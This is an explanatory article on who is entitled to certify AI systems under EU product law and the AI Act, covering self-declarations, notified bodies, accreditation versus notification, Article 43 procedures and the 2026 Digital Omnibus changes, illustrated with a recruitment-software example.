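# Who is entitled to certify AI systems as compliant or safe

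## What does it mean to certify an AI system?

To certify something is to state formally, after an assessment, that it meets written requirements. Testing firms, standards certifiers, insurers, universities and AI companies themselves now issue such statements about AI systems. In the European Union, certification falls mostly under product law, which also covers toys and machinery, because the EU AI Act of 2024 treats many AI systems as products that must meet requirements before anyone sells or uses them. A certificate with no basis in product law can still be useful, but its value then depends on who issued it and what they examined.

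Suppose a company sells software that turns job applications into a ranked shortlist for recruiters. The company calls the software "certified" in its brochure and has four documents to support the claim. The first is an EU declaration of conformity, the company's own signed statement that the software meets the EU law that applies to it. The second is a certificate from a testing firm that is a notified body, meaning that an EU member state has designated it to assess certain products under a particular EU law, in this firm's case the law on machinery. The third is a certificate for the company's AI management system. The fourth is a "safe AI" seal from a university whose researchers tried the software for a few weeks.

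All four documents may be honest, but they mean different things. The declaration is the seller's own promise. The testing firm's certificate is an outsider's verdict on the software. The management-system certificate concerns how the company organises its work, and a well-organised company can make a bad product. The seal means whatever the university decided "safe" means. A recruiter who reads only the word "certified" cannot tell which of these the company means.

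### Who assesses, and what they issue

The usual vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard from ISO and IEC, the two international organisations that write most technical standards for industry. Conformity assessment means showing that something meets the requirements that apply to it, whoever does the assessing. In first-party assessment, the company that provides the software does this itself or pays a consultant who works on its behalf and under its control. A review described as "external" can therefore still be first-party. Second-party assessment is done by someone with a user's interest in the software, such as an employer that tries it out before buying it. ISO/IEC also count regulators as second parties, reasoning that they represent the interests of users. Third-party assessment is done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest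 in the software.

People often confuse a declaration, which a first party makes, with a certification, which only a third party can give. On this usage, "self-certified" is a contradiction in terms, though the phrase is common. Accreditation is a third party's finding that an assessor is competent and impartial enough to do a particular kind of assessment. It applies to the certifier and does not show that its customers' products have passed an assessment.

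A proper certificate comes after testing, review and a decision. To test the hiring tool, testers might run a few thousand invented CVs through the software, swap male names for female ones, and measure how far the candidates move in the ranking. They write up the results in a test report. Somebody then has to review whether these were the right tests and whether there were enough of them, and somebody has to decide whether the results meet the requirements. The statement of conformity comes only after that decision. A company that presents a test report as a certificate has skipped the review and the decision, which require most of the judgement.

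| Document | Who issues it | What it conveys |
|---|---|---|
| Test report | A laboratory or test team, inside or outside the company | Results of a stated procedure |
| Audit opinion | An auditor | How far the evidence meets criteria fixed beforehand |
| Certificate | A third party | A decision that a product, organisation or person meets stated requirements |
| Declaration | The provider or manufacturer | The same kind of statement, on its own responsibility |
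| Mark | Whoever the rules of the mark allow | A visible shorthand for a declaration or a certificate |
| Official authorisation | A public authority | Permission that the law requires before sale or use |

EU law draws some of these boundaries. The European Commission's handbook on product law, the Blue Guide (Official Journal of the European Union, 2022), covers firms that do both testing and official certification. Such a firm issues ordinary test reports as an assessor, but it can issue an EU-type examination certificate only in its official role as a notified body. The certificate attests that a design or specimen meets the legal requirements, and it carries the firm's official identification number. The firm may not put that number on a report of tests that the legislation does not require.

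The CE marking, the two letters on the back of most electrical goods, is often misunderstood. The manufacturer or provider, not an authority, affixes it to state that the product meets the EU rules requiring the mark. If no such rules cover the product, the Commission regards the mark as deceptive. Unlike a new medicine, an AI hiring tool does not need official authorisation before it goes on sale in the EU.

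### What a certificate covers, and whether that makes anything safe

A certificate can cover a product, an organisation's management system or a person's skills. A certificate for the hiring tool covers one piece of software, ideally one version of it. A management-system certificate covers the company's procedures, such as who assesses risks, who keeps the records and what happens after a complaint. A certificate for a person shows that an "AI auditor" has passed an exam, but not what that auditor will find in a particular audit.

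Management systems have an official role in product law, so certifying one is easily confused with certifying a product. Some EU laws let a manufacturer show conformity partly through a quality system that a notified body has assessed. According to the Blue Guide, the manufacturer must still identify the legal requirements for the particular product and build the system around them. A general certificate under ISO 9001, the best-known quality-management standard, does not by itself show that the manufacturer has done this.

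None of these certificates is a finding that a system is safe. ISO/IEC defines a specified requirement as a stated need or expectation. If nobody has stated one about applicants with gaps in their work history, for example, software that ranks all of them last can pass every test. Safety is also a matter of degree in a way that compliance is not. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity (see the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), and a system that meets a requirement can still pose some risk.

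The finding is also limited by how the system is used and how it changes over time. Under the Act, an assessment of a high-risk system relates to its intended purpose, which the provider specifies in its instructions and sales material. An employer who bought the hiring tool to rank applicants and then uses it to pick people for redundancy is using it for a purpose nobody assessed. The software may also change after the assessment. The Act calls a later change a "substantial modification" if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. The possibility of such changes is one reason serious certifiers keep checking after they issue a certificate, and suspend or withdraw it if the product stops meeting the requirements.

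### How EU product law came to rely on declarations

European law accepts a seller's own word on some important matters. This arrangement began in the 1980s as a way to solve a problem.

European legislators had until then tried to put every technical detail of product regulation into the law itself. The Blue Guide attributes this to national authorities that did not trust businesses to be rigorous about health and safety. In some fields, such as measuring instruments, authorities even issued the certificates of conformity themselves. Until 1986 every government also had to agree to each of these laws, so the work went very slowly. In the *Cassis de Dijon* case of 1979, the Court of Justice had ruled that a member state could keep out goods lawfully sold in another only if they failed some essential requirement. Non-essential requirements could therefore no longer justify keeping a product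 out, so there was little point in spending years harmonising them.

The Council (1985), made up of ministers from the member states, adopted a resolution on 7 May 1985 that became known as the New Approach. Legislation would set only the essential requirements, and standards organisations, which are private bodies, would write voluntary technical specifications. Authorities would have to presume that a product made to the harmonised standards met the essential requirements, subject to conditions covered in a later section. A manufacturer could ignore the standards but would then have to prove conformity another way.

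The ministers accepted third-party certificates and marks, third-party test results and the manufacturer's own declaration as means of proof, and they warned against reading the resolution as a call for systematic third-party certification. Authorities would generally make spot checks on goods already on the market instead of vetting them beforehand. The ministers did not treat compliance with a standard as conclusive proof of safety. A state that found a product dangerous was to restrict or withdraw it even if its certificate was in order, and one possible explanation they foresaw for such a case was a shortcoming in the standard itself.

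Common procedures for assessing compliance were introduced in 1989 and 1990. Lawmakers now choose from eight modules, lettered A to H. Under module A the manufacturer does all the checking, while under module H a notified body assesses the manufacturer's quality system for design and production. Lawmakers are supposed to pick the least burdensome module that suits the risk.

Two acts of July 2008 then gathered the pieces into what EU lawyers call the New Legislative Framework. Regulation 765/2008 applies directly and governs accreditation and the meaning of the CE marking. Its rules on market surveillance, the checking of products already on sale, have since moved to a separate regulation. Decision 768/2008 is a set of model clauses that are not binding until lawmakers write them into a particular act or expressly refer to them. Lawmakers have done so often, and the framework now aligns 30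 EU acts, according to the European Circular Economy Stakeholder Platform's *European Commission launches public consultation on the revision of the New Legislative Framework* (2025). People in the field rely heavily on the Blue Guide, which explains how the parts fit together, but it is only guidance. The legislation is binding, and the Court of Justice has the final say on what it means.

Throughout this system, the manufacturer remains responsible for the product, even if it hires a notified body or subcontracts the design. The main argument for accepting a manufacturer's declaration is that the manufacturer knows the product best and faces the consequences if the declaration is false.

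The argument works only if somebody checks, and the record is not encouraging. *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that authorities checked 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, which the Commission itself calls insufficient. In 2025, authorities checked imported toys and small electronic devices on four large online marketplaces and found that 55% broke the rules. They chose those goods because they expected problems, so the figure cannot be generalized to other products, let alone to AI. Still, it shows that a declaration can be worth little if its author does not expect an inspection. The Commission planned to propose a revision of the 2008 framework in the third quarter of 2026, partly to address poor practice among notified bodies.

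### The AI Act and three questions to ask

The AI Act requires conformity assessment, as it defines the term, only for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official summary of the law, describes four levels of risk. The highest covers nine banned practices, including emotion recognition in workplaces. High-risk systems come next and must meet detailed requirements. Most systems fall below them and carry few duties or none. A system can be high-risk because of what people use it for (Annex III of the Act), and the Commission gives the example of software that sorts CVs for recruitment. It can also be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product that EU law already regulates (Annex I). The Act does not provide for conformity certificates for other systems, such as spam filters, even if a firm sells them.

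The recruiter can mostly make sense of the four documents and the brochure by asking three questions: who gave the issuer its authority, which criteria the issuer used, and what legal effect the result has. The third question has to be asked separately because, as ISO/IEC note, a statement of conformity does not in itself provide any legal guarantee. Any legal force it has must come from elsewhere, usually a statute or a contract.

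The company's declaration is the least independent of the four documents, but it has the clearest legal effect. Once the high-risk rules apply to the hiring tool, the Act requires the provider to make the declaration, and the criteria are the Act's requirements. An identifiable employee has to sign it and state their function, according to *EU Declaration of Conformity (EU DoC)*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency, ERA. If the declaration is false, a market surveillance authority can take action against the company.

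The management-system certificate may come from a certifier accredited for that kind of audit, which is a real credential. But the audit applies the criteria of a management standard, so the certificate cannot replace an assessment of the software. The university's only authority is its reputation, and it chose its own criteria, which it may not have published. Its seal is a private label, meaning that it is issued under a voluntary scheme and has no effect of its own under product law. Later sections show that such labels can inform buyers and can also get their issuers into trouble.

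The testing firm's certificate looks the most official of the four, but it calls for the most caution. The firm is a notified body for machinery, and that notification does not cover other products. The European Union's guide for businesses, *Conformity assessment*, warns about certifiers that issue "voluntary certificates" outside the area of their notification. It calls the practice misleading because the law does not recognise such certificates as proof of compliance. Even if the firm tested the hiring tool carefully, its certificate has no more official standing than the university's seal as evidence that the tool complies with the AI Act.

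## Which AI systems may their makers assess themselves?

The company behind the hiring tool must do its own assessment, because the AI Act offers no official outside assessment for recruitment software. The same is true of most uses that the Act lists as high-risk. Article 43 sets the procedure for each type of high-risk system. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote the part of that article on products such as toys and medical devices.

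The procedure depends on which annex a system falls under. Annex III covers eight areas of use, with biometrics in point 1 and critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes in points 2 to 8. Section A of Annex I lists product laws that follow the New Legislative Framework, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices. Section B lists laws on cars, aircraft, trains and a few other products.

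| Type of system | Who assesses it under Article 43 |
|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8 | The provider alone, by internal control |
| Annex III, point 1 (biometrics) | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| Annex I, Section A | Whoever the product's own law requires, with the AI Act's requirements added |
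| Both Annex III and Annex I, Section A | As for Section A |
| Annex I, Section B | Nobody, because only the sector's own law governs assessment |
| Any other system | Nobody |

Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt when suitable standards are missing. Whoever assesses a system checks it against the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

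The Omnibus also added a list of codes that define what each notified body may assess. The list has codes for products and for three kinds of biometric system, but none for recruitment, credit scoring or exam marking. Member states therefore cannot designate any firm, however competent, as a notified body for the hiring tool.

### How a provider assesses its own system

Internal control, as described in Annex VI, consists of three checks. The company first verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's rules for such systems. It then examines the technical documentation to decide whether the tool meets the Section 2 requirements. Finally, it verifies that its design and development process and its arrangements for monitoring the tool after sale match the documentation. The last check matters because well-written documentation can still describe the product inaccurately.

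Most of the work goes into that file. Annex IV, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, lists its full contents. For the hiring tool, the company must explain what the software optimises for, where the training CVs came from and how people labelled them. It must also report how accurate the tool is for particular groups of applicants and what the company's tests found about discrimination. The responsible staff must date and sign the test reports. A company that has not applied harmonised standards must describe in detail what it did instead. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

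The Act also requires the provider to test against metrics and thresholds it has set beforehand, but does not specify the thresholds. Before swapping male names for female ones on its test CVs, the company would have to decide how large a change in a candidate's ranking counts as a failure.

If the company concludes that the tool complies, it draws up the EU declaration of conformity, which it must keep available to the authorities for ten years after the tool goes on the market. If several EU product laws require a declaration, a single document must cover them all. The hiring tool processes personal data, so its declaration must also state that the tool complies with EU data protection law, although Annex VI contains no separate check of that.

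The provider then adds the CE marking. For software, the marking is digital, and users must be able to reach it easily through the interface or a machine-readable code. If a notified body was responsible for the assessment, its identification number follows the marking. The hiring tool's marking will have no number, so a buyer can see that the provider did the assessment itself.

Before selling the tool, the company must register itself and the tool in an EU database and include the instructions for use and a copy of the declaration. Entries for police, migration and border systems go into a section closed to the public, and providers of critical infrastructure systems register nationally. Annex I products must be registered this way only if they also fall under Annex III.

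A system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if only existing customers use the changed version. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications. A hiring tool that retrains every month within limits set out in its documentation can therefore continue without monthly reassessments, but one that starts scoring video interviews probably needs a new assessment. Under internal control, the provider also decides whether a new assessment is needed. Where a notified body has certified the system, the provider must report changes that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether they require a new assessment.

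### Listed systems that escape, and the general chatbot

A provider can also conclude that its system is not high-risk at all, even though the system's use appears in Annex III. Article 6(3) allows this if the system poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. One of four conditions must hold:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done.
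- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment that Annex III covers.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk if its use is on the list. Profiling roughly means processing personal data automatically to evaluate people. The hiring tool evaluates applicants to rank them, so it cannot use the exception. Software that only converts CVs into a uniform layout could plausibly use it.

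The provider has to write down its reasoning before the system goes on sale, register the system, and hand over the reasoning if an authority asks. Until July 2026 the Act also required a short summary of the reasoning in the database entry. The European Union deleted that requirement to cut costs, arguing that registration was still crucial for public accountability but should be more proportionate. The entry still has to name the condition the provider relies on. Outsiders will be able to see that a company considers its product "preparatory" but not why, so they will find it hard to challenge the classification without an authority's help.

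A general chatbot normally needs no such exception, because its use is not on the list and it is not part of a regulated product. Its provider does not declare conformity or affix a CE marking under the AI Act. It still has other duties, such as making sure people know they are talking to a machine where that is not obvious, and the Act has separate rules for the general-purpose model the chatbot runs on.

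The answer depends on the chatbot's intended purpose. If its provider advertises it as a way to shortlist job applicants, the advertisement helps define that purpose, and the employment entry in Annex III applies. If a recruitment firm builds a shortlisting product on the chatbot and sells it under its own name, the firm is the new product's provider and must assess it.

The recruitment firm may need information that only the chatbot company has. If someone turns an existing system into a high-risk one, the amended Article 25 requires the original provider to share documentation and known failure modes and to give technical access. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk system. The recruitment firm would then depend on the supply agreement that the Act separately requires between the provider of a high-risk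 system and its suppliers.

### Remote face identification

Software that compares faces on a railway station's cameras with a watchlist carries out remote biometric identification. Point 1 of Annex III covers this, along with emotion recognition and software that sorts people by sensitive characteristics. Software that only confirms that a person is who they claim to be, as when a phone unlocks for its owner, does not count as remote identification.

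The company may use internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards in full or has applied common specifications. Otherwise, including when neither exists, it must go to a notified body. If the Commission has published a standard with a restriction, the notified body is involved only for the restricted part. The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and it can demand more tests.

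A provider that uses the notified-body procedure can normally choose its notified body. If the software is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, however, the market surveillance authority, which is a public body, does the assessment. Once suitable standards exist, a company that follows them in full could assess its own police face-identification system without using that procedure.

Some uses of an AI system are unlawful even if the system passes its assessment. The Act bans police from identifying faces in real time in public places except for a few purposes, such as searching for an abduction victim. Even for those purposes, police generally must first get authorisation from a judge or an independent authority.

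### Products that have their own safety law

For toys, lifts and other products in Section A of Annex I, the AI Act adds requirements to an assessment that product law already demands. An AI system that is such a product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk on that basis only if the product requires third-party conformity assessment. The Omnibus narrowed both conditions. AI used solely for convenience or performance no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. An outside assessment no longer counts if it is required only for reasons unrelated to health or safety, such as radio interference.

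Under the amended Article 43(3), manufacturers keep whatever choice of procedure their sector's law gives them, and high-risk status alone does not oblige them to choose one with an outside assessor. The second condition caused confusion on this point because, if AI is high-risk only in products that require third-party assessment, it is natural to conclude that every such product must go to a notified body.

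EU toy law lets a manufacturer assess a toy itself if it has applied harmonised standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements. For a toy robot that uses AI to stop its arm before it pinches a child's fingers, the AI Act allows this only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the Section 2 requirements. If the available AI standards cover everything except human oversight, for example, the manufacturer loses the option and needs the outside examination that toy law provides for other cases.

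A toy's AI can still make third-party assessment necessary if the standards have a gap or the manufacturer has not fully applied them. The high-risk label alone is not enough. This distinction may seem minor to a manufacturer waiting for standards. The 2024 text already contained the condition, and the Omnibus mainly added assurance about it.

The new wording also leaves unclear whether manufacturers without a notified body must involve one. It requires an assessment of the manufacturer's quality management system under provisions that give this task to a notified body, and it makes no express exception for manufacturers that have none. The European Union states in the recitals, the explanatory part of the regulation, that these products do not automatically need a notified body. It is sensible to read the provisions as applying only where one is already involved, but a recital cannot override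 the articles, and the point may need official guidance.

Some systems fall under both annexes. Software that decides which emergency patients are seen first is listed in Annex III, and if that were all that applied, its provider would use internal control. If the software is also a medical device, the provider must follow the medical device procedure, which may well involve a notified body. The overlap can also displace the special rule for biometrics, because an emotion-recognition system covered by toy law follows the toy procedure instead.

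The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so Article 43 and most of the rest of the Act no longer apply to AI in machines. The Commission must instead write matching AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. That regulation will determine whether a manufacturer can assess its own machine. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those made for the AI Act. The move is supposed to leave the level of protection unchanged, but this depends on rules the Commission has yet to adopt.

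The rules for products still in Section A may change too. By 2 August 2027, the Commission has to specify where the laws covering those products already protect people at least as well as particular AI Act requirements, so that those requirements can be limited.

### Diagnostic imaging and the medical device reform

Software that marks suspected tumours on scans is a medical device. Under the current device rules, software that informs a diagnosis generally falls into a class that a notified body must assess, and the manufacturer cannot avoid this by following standards. The software is therefore high-risk under the AI Act, and the device assessment also covers the Section 2 requirements. Outside assessment is more firmly established here than in the other three cases.

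That may change. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform of the EU's two medical device regulations that would also move them from Section A to Section B, as the Omnibus has since done with machinery. On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's public health committee voted on its position. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports in *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, with some changes.

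TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warned the same day that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. In *Medizinprodukte*, it made a similar complaint about the national governments' position but welcomed some progress. Its members earn money from independent checks, so it is not a neutral observer, but its mention of AI Act exemptions suggests that this part of the reform is still under consideration.

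If devices move to Section B, Article 43 will stop applying to imaging software. A notified body could still have to examine the software under device law, which applies independently of Article 43. The criteria would then come from device law, so the AI requirements would bind the manufacturer only so far as device law included them. If the reform put the software in a lower risk class, the manufacturer might no longer need an outside assessment.

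The committee's vote did not change the law. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text, so a manufacturer planning today has to assume that the Section A rules will apply.

### What an assessment done now is worth

The high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, rather than on the original dates of 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The Commission had wanted to link the delay to the readiness of standards and other support, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman, notes that the final law has fixed dates. If the standards are late, the rules will still start, and providers of biometric systems will need a notified body or common specifications.

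The delay covers the sections of the Act that classify systems as high-risk, set the requirements and impose duties on providers. Article 43 was not postponed, but it has no practical effect until those sections apply. A company that runs the three internal-control checks on its hiring tool in December 2026 is therefore doing so before the Act requires them. Starting early is useful, since data records and test logs are much easier to create during development than to reconstruct later. But the company will have to recheck the tool before it relies on the result, because by the end of 2027 the software will probably have changed and new standards may be available.

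Some systems will never need the assessment. The Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market on the relevant start date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The European Union explains that once one unit has been lawfully sold, further units of the same type and model can go on sale without certification as long as the design stays the same. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 could remain on sale for years without a declaration under the AI Act. This gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and to avoid improving the product afterwards. Frequent updates will probably end the exemption for much software. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

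### Should makers judge themselves where rights are at stake?

The argument that makers face the consequences of a false declaration is much weaker when the people harmed cannot see the harm and are not the customers. Parents notice and complain when a toy injures children, but a rejected job applicant seldom learns how hiring software ranked her, let alone how it ranked everyone else.

The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius were among those who criticised the Commission's draft in 2021 for relying so heavily on providers' own assessments. Self-assessment is a problem even when providers are honest. The Act requires the risk that remains after all precautions to be "acceptable", and under internal control the provider decides what is acceptable, although it has an interest in selling the system. An engineer can measure how hard a robot arm pinches, but how much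 worse a hiring tool may treat women than men is partly a moral and legal question.

The objection is stronger because the self-assessed uses include police lie detectors and software that helps officials examine asylum applications. The people subject to these systems have little power and usually cannot opt out. Yet providers can sell the systems without any outside assessment, while lifts often undergo more independent checking.

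Defenders of the Act reply that the procedure should be proportionate. Internal control changes only who checks the requirements, not the requirements themselves. Outside checks also cost money that small companies may not have. This is a fair argument against sending every listed system to a notified body, but not for treating all seven areas the same way, since they range from exam monitoring to asylum.

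The shortage of assessors is a better reason to allow self-assessment. The preamble to the 2024 Act limits outside assessment, at least at first, because existing certifiers have experience in product safety and the listed uses pose different risks. A firm that is good at testing lifts may not know how to test for discrimination. If the law required outside certificates before there were qualified assessors, useful products would be delayed or unqualified firms would approve them. In 2026 the European Union said compliance had proved harder than expected, partly because of delays in setting up national conformity assessment frameworks. But this is an argument for delaying outside assessment, and it gets weaker as assessors gain experience.

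Another reply is that authorities can supervise systems after sale. They can inspect a provider's file and act against a false declaration. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can obtain the documentation through the market surveillance authority. But authorities use these powers after people have started using the system, and only if somebody decides to look. Given how few ordinary products the authorities check, this is the least convincing of the three replies. It would be more convincing if authorities routinely tested hiring and credit software themselves instead of waiting for complaints from people who do not know they have a reason to complain.

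Under Article 43(6) of the Act, the Commission can extend all or part of the notified-body procedure to the systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III without a new law, although Parliament or the member states can block this. The Commission must consider how well internal control has protected people and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. It will have little direct evidence about internal control until mandatory self-assessments begin in December 2027.

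## How does a body become entitled to certify under EU law?

A certificate for face-identification software has official standing under the AI Act only if a notified body for that kind of system issued it. DEKRA (2026), a large testing company, announced on 10 March that the Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited it for three kinds of biometric AI: systems that identify people at a distance, recognise emotions, or categorise people by their traits. It described itself as "now authorized" to assess all three. *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems*, a report in the trade publication Biometric Update, repeated the claim and called DEKRA the first officially authorised organisation for such work.

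Accreditation does not confer that authority. A certifier gets it through notification, in which a member state formally tells the Commission and the other member states that it has checked the certifier and designated it. Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification*, a page from Germany's network regulator, explains that an assessor can operate as a notified body only after this has happened. (The same page wrongly suggests that every high-risk system needs a notified body.)

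### What the applicant has to be

Article 31 of the Act, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, sets the conditions. The applicant must have legal personality under the law of a member state, so that providers can sign contracts with it and sue it. It needs liability insurance, unless the state takes on the liability or does the assessments itself. It also needs suitable cybersecurity, which matters because it may hold other companies' training data.

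Competence will be harder to show. The applicant must have enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff permanently available, with experience of the relevant types of AI, data, and the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A team of camera engineers would not be enough, because someone must also judge whether a provider's human oversight arrangements are adequate. The applicant can subcontract particular tests if the provider agrees, but the subcontractor must also meet the Article 31 conditions. The applicant takes full responsibility for the subcontractor's work, and its own staff must know enough to evaluate the results.

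The certifier must be independent of the provider, of anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and of the provider's competitors, because a certifier with ties to a rival could delay a product or leak what it learned. The certifier, its top managers and its assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, but the certifier may use an assessed system that it needs for its own operations.

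They also must not do anything that might compromise their judgement in the work their notification covers, and the Act specifically mentions consultancy. A firm that helped a company write its software's technical documentation cannot then approve that documentation. It is less clear how far the ban extends within a corporate group. The article names the certifier, its management and its staff, but not a sister company that sells AI advice under the same brand. The certifier still has a general duty to safeguard its impartiality, so a careful notifying authority would ask about the sister company, though others might not.

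### From accreditation to notification

The certifier applies to the notifying authority of the member state where it is based. It describes the assessments it wants to do and the types of AI system it considers itself competent to assess, and it attaches an accreditation certificate if it has one. Accreditation is optional, but a certifier without it has to give the authority all the documents needed to verify that it meets Article 31 and to continue monitoring it.

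Regulation 765/2008 allows each member state only one accreditation body, so a certifier cannot choose among several in its own country. The regulation treats accreditation as an exercise of public authority and the last level of control over certifiers. If accreditation bodies competed for customers, a certifier rejected by a strict one could pay a lenient one instead.

An accreditation certificate records a technical finding. It can confirm that a body meets every condition in Article 31, but it does not give that body official powers. Those come through notification, a member state's decision to take responsibility for the certifier before the rest of the EU, where its certificates will also count. A member state may have its accreditation body assess and monitor applicants, and Hungary has also made its accreditation authority the notifying authority. Even then, the officials who decide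 on a notification must not be the ones who assessed the applicant.

Once the notifying authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states through the Commission's electronic system. They then have two weeks to object if the notification rests on an accreditation certificate, or two months if it rests on other documents. An applicant without accreditation also has more paperwork to submit. If someone objects, the Commission consults the member states concerned and the applicant, and then decides. If nobody objects, the applicant can start work as a notified body.

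The Commission also gives each notified body a single identification number, even if several EU laws apply to its work. A firm that has certified lifts for twenty years would put the same number beside the CE marking on a face-identification system. A buyer therefore cannot tell from the number whether the firm was entitled to assess AI, but can check in NANDO, the Commission's public database of notified bodies, which shows the activities each notification covers.

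DEKRA's accreditation puts it on the two-week track, but an authority still has to notify it. Three months after DEKRA's announcement, Dutch law had not yet settled who could notify a certifier of biometric AI. The Netherlands had only draft legislation by 17 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks how member states apply the Act. The draft would make ten sectoral authorities, including the data protection authority, responsible for notification.

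DEKRA advised manufacturers to get certified before August 2026, when the high-risk rules were then due to start. A manufacturer that took this advice should compare the date on its certificate with the date the assessor was notified under the AI Act. A certificate from an assessor that was accredited but not yet notified is a private label, even if the tests were exactly the same. The same check applies to certificates from DEKRA's competitors. Entries in NANDO can change at any time, so the manufacturer should keep a dated copy of what it finds there.

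### What the scope codes cover

The scope codes added in July 2026 are in Annex XIV, where the European Union divided them into three families.

| Code family | Number of codes | What the codes identify | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIP | 11 | The product law that applies | AIP 0111, medical devices |
| AIB | 3 | The kind of biometric system | AIB 0201, remote biometric identification |
| AIH | 8 | The underlying technology | AIH 0204, machine learning on images and video |

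The code families are used in combination. An assessor of face-identification software for station cameras would presumably need AIB 0201 for the use and AIH 0204 for the technology. An assessor of software that marks suspected tumours on scans would presumably need AIP 0111 and AIH 0204. The technology codes are there because a firm that knows toys well may not know how to test a talking toy that runs on a language model.

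Some of the technology codes are broad. AIH 0301 covers all generative AI, although a laboratory that is good at examining image generators may be poor at examining chatbots. AIH 0401 covers "emerging" technologies, including AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The Commission can add, move or remove codes as technology changes, unless Parliament or the member states object.

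The three kinds of biometric AI covered by DEKRA's accreditation match the three AIB codes, although the company announced the accreditation four months before the codes became law. DEKRA's notification would use the codes, so a buyer would also want to see which technologies the notification includes.

### Firms that already certify other products

Many candidates already certify products such as medical devices or lifts. The 2026 amendments allow them a single application and a single assessment covering both the product's own law and the AI Act, but only where the product's own law sets up such a procedure. A firm already recognised under several product laws has to apply only once under the AI Act, and it can reuse its existing certificates and documents as evidence.

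Existing notified bodies can also temporarily assess AI in the products they already cover, such as medical devices, before they are designated under the AI Act. They can do this only if their existing notification included a check that they meet the AI Act's rules on independence, integrity and competence, including the rule about staff who understand AI. The amendments tightened this condition. A lift certifier notified in 2015 may well have no such check on file.

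Firms using this power must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to the preamble, the power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, but the high-risk rules for AI in products do not start until 2 August 2028. If the preamble is right, the power ends six months before any manufacturer has to use it.

The article only sets a date for applying, and nothing in it takes the power to certify away from a firm that has applied and is waiting for an answer. This reading is probably correct, because it makes more sense and a preamble cannot override an article. Still, a manufacturer choosing an assessor for the autumn of 2028 would be wise to ask whether the designation has been granted.

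The temporary power does not cover biometric AI, because it applies only to products with their own EU safety law, and face identification has none. A firm that wants to assess such systems must first obtain a designation under the AI Act.

### What a notified body examines

A company that builds face-identification software without fully applying the harmonised standards needs an outside assessment. Under Annex VII, it asks a notified body to examine its quality management system and technical documentation, and must declare in writing that it has not made the same application to another notified body. If refused, it can apply to another body, but notified bodies must tell each other about the certificates they refuse.

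The assessors check the provider's quality management system against Article 17 of the Act, which covers procedures for design, testing and data, among other things. They then examine the documentation. Where needed, they get full access to the data the provider used for training, validation and testing, remotely if necessary. They can demand further evidence or tests, and if the provider's tests do not satisfy them, they must run adequate ones themselves.

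Access to the model is more restricted. Assessors can examine the trained model and its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, only if this is necessary, all other reasonable means have failed, and they give reasons for the request. Companies have good reason to want this limit, because a model's parameters are often the most valuable thing they own. But an assessor who is satisfied with the paperwork and the company's own test results can issue a certificate without running the software. How much an outside assessment adds therefore depends heavily on how easily the assessors are satisfied.

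If the software passes, the notified body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate", which identifies the software, gives the conclusions and lists any conditions. If it fails, the notified body must refuse the certificate and explain why in detail. If it fails because of its training data, the company has to retrain the system before applying again.

After issuing a certificate, the notified body audits the company periodically, can enter the premises where the company develops and tests the software, and may test the certified system again. If a planned change does not require a new assessment, the notified body can approve it with a supplement to the certificate.

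Products covered by the laws in Section A of Annex I are assessed under those laws, and Annex VII's rules on quality management, data, extra tests and access to models also apply.

### How a certificate comes to an end

A certificate lasts at most four years for a system listed in Annex III, such as face identification, and at most five years for one in a product covered by Annex I. The provider can have it extended repeatedly, up to the same maximum each time, after a reassessment. Four years is a long time in AI, so the certificate makes sense only because the notified body is supposed to keep auditing and to review every significant change.

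If the notified body finds that the software no longer meets the requirements, it sets a deadline for the provider to fix the problem. If the provider misses the deadline, the notified body suspends, withdraws or restricts the certificate, in proportion to the problem, and gives its reasons. Providers must be able to appeal its decisions.

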